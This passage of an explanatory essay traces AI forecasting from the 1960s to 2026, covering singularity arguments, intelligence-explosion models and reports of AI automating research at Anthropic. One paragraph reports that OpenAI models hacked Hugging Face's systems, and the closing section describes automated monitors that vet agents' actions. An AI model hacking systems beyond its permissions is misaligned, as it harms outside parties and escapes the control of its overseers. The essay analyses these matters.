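| Olympiad gold (specialists) | 2022 | 8 | 3 |
| Olympiad gold (superforecasters) | 2022 | 13 | 3 |
| Major open mathematics problem (AI researchers) | 2024 | about 30 | less than 2 |

Checking early biases the recent rows. In 2026, a forecast for 2054 can only look too slow, and forecasts that AI will fail to meet on time are still open. But this bias does not explain the whole pattern. Forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. On FrontierMath, AI beat the score Todd forecast for 2026 a year early.

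Todd blames his errors on two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he could not tell whether this would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. Where low scores grow exponentially, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20, so a forecaster who adds two points each time will soon be far too low.

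### The two periods compared

In each period, the same forecasters underestimated change in one field and overestimated it in another. RAND's experts underestimated population growth and were too optimistic about fusion power. The participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen from renewable energy and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Neither general caution among forecasters nor a general acceleration of technology would produce this pattern.

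In both the 1960s and 2025, people who built AI systems gave some of the earliest dates. The 1960s dates were decades too early, but in 2025 the leaders of AI companies came closer than any other group in Todd's comparison. However, their recent forecasts covered only months or a few years, and Simon might also have done well if he had predicted only what programs would do by 1967.

Forecasts of social and economic effects have changed more. RAND's automation panel expected office automation to displace a quarter of the workforce during the 1970s, but total employment rose that decade. Todd and most other recent forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026, and so far they have been right. AI's abilities have therefore outrun expectations, but its measured effects on the whole economy have not.

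There is also no simple rule for how much to trust a recent burst of progress. Todd's forecast was too slow because he gave too little weight to the latest trend in AI. The RAND space panel gave heavy weight to the latest trend in space flight and wrongly expected people on Mars by 2000.

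## What later arguments about AI took from the 1960s

By the 2000s, people were using the word "singularity" for several different ideas. Yudkowsky (2007) objected to this and separated three schools of thought, giving each a "core" claim and a bolder "strong" claim. All three schools have recognisable precursors in the 1960s.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | 1960s ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
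| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely | Stine's essay |
| Event horizon | Minds greater than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything after such minds exist | Vinge's first stories |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can create still smarter ones | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and intelligence soon runs far beyond the human level | Good's 1965 paper |

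Of the 1960s writers, Good fits Yudkowsky's schools most closely, and Yudkowsky lists him alongside himself as an advocate of the intelligence explosion. For accelerating change, he lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil and, with a question mark, Toffler. Stine also fits that school because he thought a curve could predict when an invention would arrive, although his curve went vertical and the school's curves are usually exponential. Vinge is the only advocate listed for the event horizon, but the strong claim that people can't predict the future after smarter minds appear dates from his later essays. In his story "Bookworm, Run!", General Pederson is still making forecasts on the last page.

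Yudkowsky thought the core claims supported one another, while the strong claims tended to conflict. Suppose somebody uses Moore's law to forecast the power of a computer in 2099, but minds greater than ours arrive in 2040. On the strong event-horizon view, nobody can forecast what happens after 2040. On the strong explosion view, the Moore's law forecast is too low, because machines that think at the speed of transistors will have taken over from the human engineers who produced the old doubling time.

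The idea of an intelligence explosion also conflicts with the idea of an event horizon, beyond which people cannot predict what superhuman minds will do. Anyone who expects machines to keep redesigning themselves until they reach physical limits is predicting what such minds will choose.

These conflicts arise only when people apply the claims to the same things over the same period. In 1993, Vinge avoided most of them by using a hardware trend to predict when superhuman minds would arrive, but not extrapolating any trend beyond that point.

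### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil, who developed early software for reading printed text, set out his theory in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He describes technical progress in almost the same way as Stine, as an envelope of S-curves. In a reply to a critic on the website Edge, he wrote that "the shift to another paradigm" turns the series of S-curves into lasting exponential growth.

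Kurzweil improved on Stine in three ways. He used one unit throughout, the calculations per second that a thousand dollars could buy, and followed it from punched-card machines through relays, valves and transistors to chips. He also attributed the growth to positive feedback, in which people use the methods from one stage of progress to create the next (Kurzweil, 2004, *What's Your Law?*). Finally, his curves stay finite at every date.

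*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Ray Kurzweil forecasts an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029, and a billionfold increase in human intelligence, through merging with machines, by 2045. His curve has no finite-time singularity, so 2045 is only the year in which he expects a growing quantity to become very large. A threshold of a millionfold would give an earlier date on the same curve.

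Kurzweil also predicted that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, assuming that the rate doubles every decade. Smooth doubling gives about 15,000 years, while applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade gives about 20,000. The difference hardly matters because nobody has a unit for general progress, a problem that Heinlein's curve also had.

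Kurzweil's explanation for new S-curves is weaker than his data on computing. He thought that as one technology nears its limit, the pressure to find another increases. That pressure doesn't ensure that anyone will find one. Aircraft makers had plenty of reason to look for a faster successor to the Boeing 707, but passengers still travel at about its speed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil claims that the trend makes the singularity inevitable, but the trend can't guarantee that because it depends on finding new technologies.

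### Chalmers's repair of Good's argument

Good began with a machine that already surpassed everyone at everything. Chalmers started lower and divided the route into stages. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

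1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise of Chalmers's argument holds only if no defeater, such as a war or a ban, intervenes. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument doesn't depend on dates like Good's. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

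For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people could eventually copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight. The second premise depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers required an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproduction doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain has the same limit, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. He thought machine learning would probably be extendible.

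The third premise contains Good's argument, and Chalmers identified its main assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine ten per cent more intelligent than its designer can make a successor ten per cent more intelligent again, enough such steps lead to AI++. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever. A hundred steps might be enough, since a ten per cent gain repeated a hundred times multiplies the starting value by nearly 14,000.

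The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained, on the website of the technology think tank IEET, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines them in terms of "intelligence", which it leaves undefined. Chalmers partly answered this by showing that he could make the argument without the word. It requires only an ability, such as programming, that helps a system create others with more of that ability, and a link between it and abilities people care about. Better programming might lead to better science, but it is less clear that it would lead to wisdom or happiness.

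### When research feeds on itself

The proportionality thesis concerns how much each machine can improve on the last, but not how long the improvement takes. For that, researchers have adapted the equation that linked population to ideas. Let A now be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips, and let N be the number of researchers. Then

A'/A = gN/A^b,

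where g is a constant and, as before, a larger b means that improvements get harder to find more quickly.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so N rises in proportion to A. If r stands for 1/b, and g absorbs the constant of proportion, the equation becomes

A' = gA^(2 − 1/r).

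The return to research effort, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes one year.

| Returns | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 2 | 5.8 | 68 | infinite | infinite |
| r = 1.2 | 2 | 4.4 | 11 | 113 | infinite |
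| r = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |
| r = 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 11 |

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after 3.4 years when r is 2 or 9.2 years when r is 1.2. If r equals 1, the harder problems offset the extra researchers and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth is linear when r is 0.5.

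The infinite values mean only that software would reach the limit set by the chips. If that limit is close, a value of r slightly above 1 could therefore matter less than it seems. Large changes could still occur with r slightly below 1 if AI researchers start out working very fast.

Bloom and his colleagues' figures for the whole American economy correspond to an r of about a third, which means each doubling takes four times as long as the last. An intelligence explosion through software therefore requires AI research to respond much more to effort than research in general does.

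### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year while effort doubles every eighteen months, r is 1.5. The estimate depends heavily on how accurately they measure effort. If effort actually doubled every nine months, r would be 0.75, and the forecast would change from an explosion to a slowdown.

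Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025, for the research organisation Forethought, that r could well be high enough for progress to accelerate. A second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. It also assumed that full automation would at first speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, and that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits.

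Drawing many random values from these ranges gave a chance of about 60 per cent that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20 per cent for at least ten years. The paper also assumed a chance of about 60 per cent that r exceeds 1, so the simulation mainly works out the consequences of the researchers' beliefs about r and the other two quantities, and doesn't provide new evidence for those beliefs.

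The data are thin. Both Forethought papers rely heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and his colleagues published in 2024. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* accepts that these estimates leave a substantial chance that r is above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But it argues that the data are weak and the models omit important factors, and it recommends controlled experiments. Even a good estimate for image recognition might not apply to a system that does research.

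Software efficiency has improved faster in recent years. If it has risen tenfold a year, faster than either staff or computing power, the same calculation puts r above 1. But AI companies increased staff and computing power together, so this estimate doesn't show what would happen if only the number of AI researchers rose.

### Computing power and slow experiments

An AI researcher has to test ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments, making the thinking instant would only double the project's speed. When research effort in the model depends equally on AI labour and on computing power for experiments, doubling the labour alone raises effort by only 41 per cent, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

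Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how far labour can replace computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one version of their model, labour was a good substitute, so plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce chips. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed to test leading AI models, labour could hardly replace computing power. A software explosion is possible under the first version and probably impossible under the second. Data from four companies over about ten years isn't enough to choose between them.

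Davidson has argued that AI researchers would find ways around the shortage. They could choose experiments more carefully, learn more from small models and stop unpromising runs early. More efficient software would also let them run experiments of the same quality with less computing power. This seems right for many improvements, but some methods fail only at full size, which researchers can't discover from small models.

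Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback from improvements in software, in chip design and in chip production. If a shortage of chips meant that better software wasn't enough, AI might also design better chips, and then help build and run the factories that make them. Each addition strengthens the feedback but slows it down, because companies can release new software within months but need years to build a chip factory. An intelligence explosion that needed all three would resemble a very fast industrial revolution more than the bomb in Good's metaphor.

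### Slow adoption

"AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that even rapid progress in the laboratory might change society slowly. By "normal" they meant that people would remain in control of AI and that its effects would spread over decades. They did not mean that AI was unimportant, since they counted electricity and the internet as normal too.

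Some later writers on AI distinguished between inventing new AI methods, developing products and adopting them. Adoption depends on how quickly people and organisations change their habits, rules and equipment. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

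Dangerous mistakes also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor described a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer reported good results, but when researchers tested it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. After that, a hospital will reasonably want evidence before it buys another program, and collecting evidence takes time however capable the program is.

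This argument comes more from the 1966 automation commission than from Stine or Good. The commission's figures showed that companies took almost as long as before to develop products. AI use has also spread unevenly, as earlier technologies did. In its September 2025 Economic Index report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that Claude use in Singapore was 4.6 times what the country's working-age population would suggest, while use in India was about a quarter of the expected level and use in Nigeria a fifth.

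Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that many people adopt AI long before their employers have a policy on it. A doctor, for example, can ask a chatbot a question without waiting for the hospital to buy anything. They also argued that a sufficiently capable AI could fit into a workplace much as a new employee does, so employers would not have to redesign the workplace first. In a joint article in November 2025, members of both camps agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that it would stop being normal if somebody built and deployed such a system soon. They still disagreed about how likely that was.

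Some effects of AI don't depend on adoption. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face had not chosen to use those models. Careful buyers can delay the benefits of AI, but they have less control over this kind of harm.

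AI research is the other important exception. The company that builds a model can use it the same day on work its staff already do on computers. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories would do little to delay an intelligence explosion that took place mostly inside AI companies.

### Automated AI research in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the estimate uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, but it had not reached AL5 in any area.

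Anthropic based the figure on internal messages and documents rated by its own models, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentage. The figure measures the share of work Claude did, not how much faster the work got done. If that 26 per cent had taken people no time and nothing else had changed, the staff would have worked 1.35 times as fast. Supervising Claude takes time, which lowers the speedup, but Claude also helped with most of the remaining work, which raises it.

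A better measure came in November from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining data on the company's unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

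The estimate is based mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If so, AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

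Other choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow starting period would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration.

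Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that publishing exactly what drove the speed-up might show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it was hard to tell how much AI was speeding up research.

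Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence. People are poor judges of their own speed. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster when they had taken 19 per cent longer. Even an accurate answer would describe only one person's tasks, and a company whose staff write code twelve times as fast doesn't necessarily produce better models twelve times as fast.

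By June 2026, human review of code had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic had also tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. It was also improving, then, at a task closer to what Good had in mind than writing code is.

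Evidence from outside Anthropic also points to acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four measures of AI ability, then tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven.

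Stine never tested his curve on figures he had left out, so this improves on his method. But a single drop in the doubling time doesn't show that growth is hyperbolic. A change from one exponential to a steeper one would look the same, and a new training method could cause such a change.

### What this means for Good's premise

The 2026 evidence supports the idea that machines can speed up the design of their successors well before they surpass people at everything. Good didn't claim this, but Minsky's conditions for self-improvement allowed for it, and Chalmers noted that the process could in principle begin below the human level. Both were closer to what happened than Good was with his "critical size".

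The evidence doesn't yet show that the process can sustain itself. Between February and August, AI took over a growing share of the research, and progress can speed up for that reason even if r is below 1. That source of speedup ends once AI does all the work, and only then would continued acceleration depend on r. Anthropic was also still adding chips, so its results don't show what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply.

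METR's researchers saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but they had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times and were not confident in this conclusion. In their separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

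Good's condition that the machine be docile is now a practical matter. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Another automated system checked each action before an agent carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in the month. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12 per cent. People decide how to divide that computing power, but they already rely on machines to monitor most of what other machines do.
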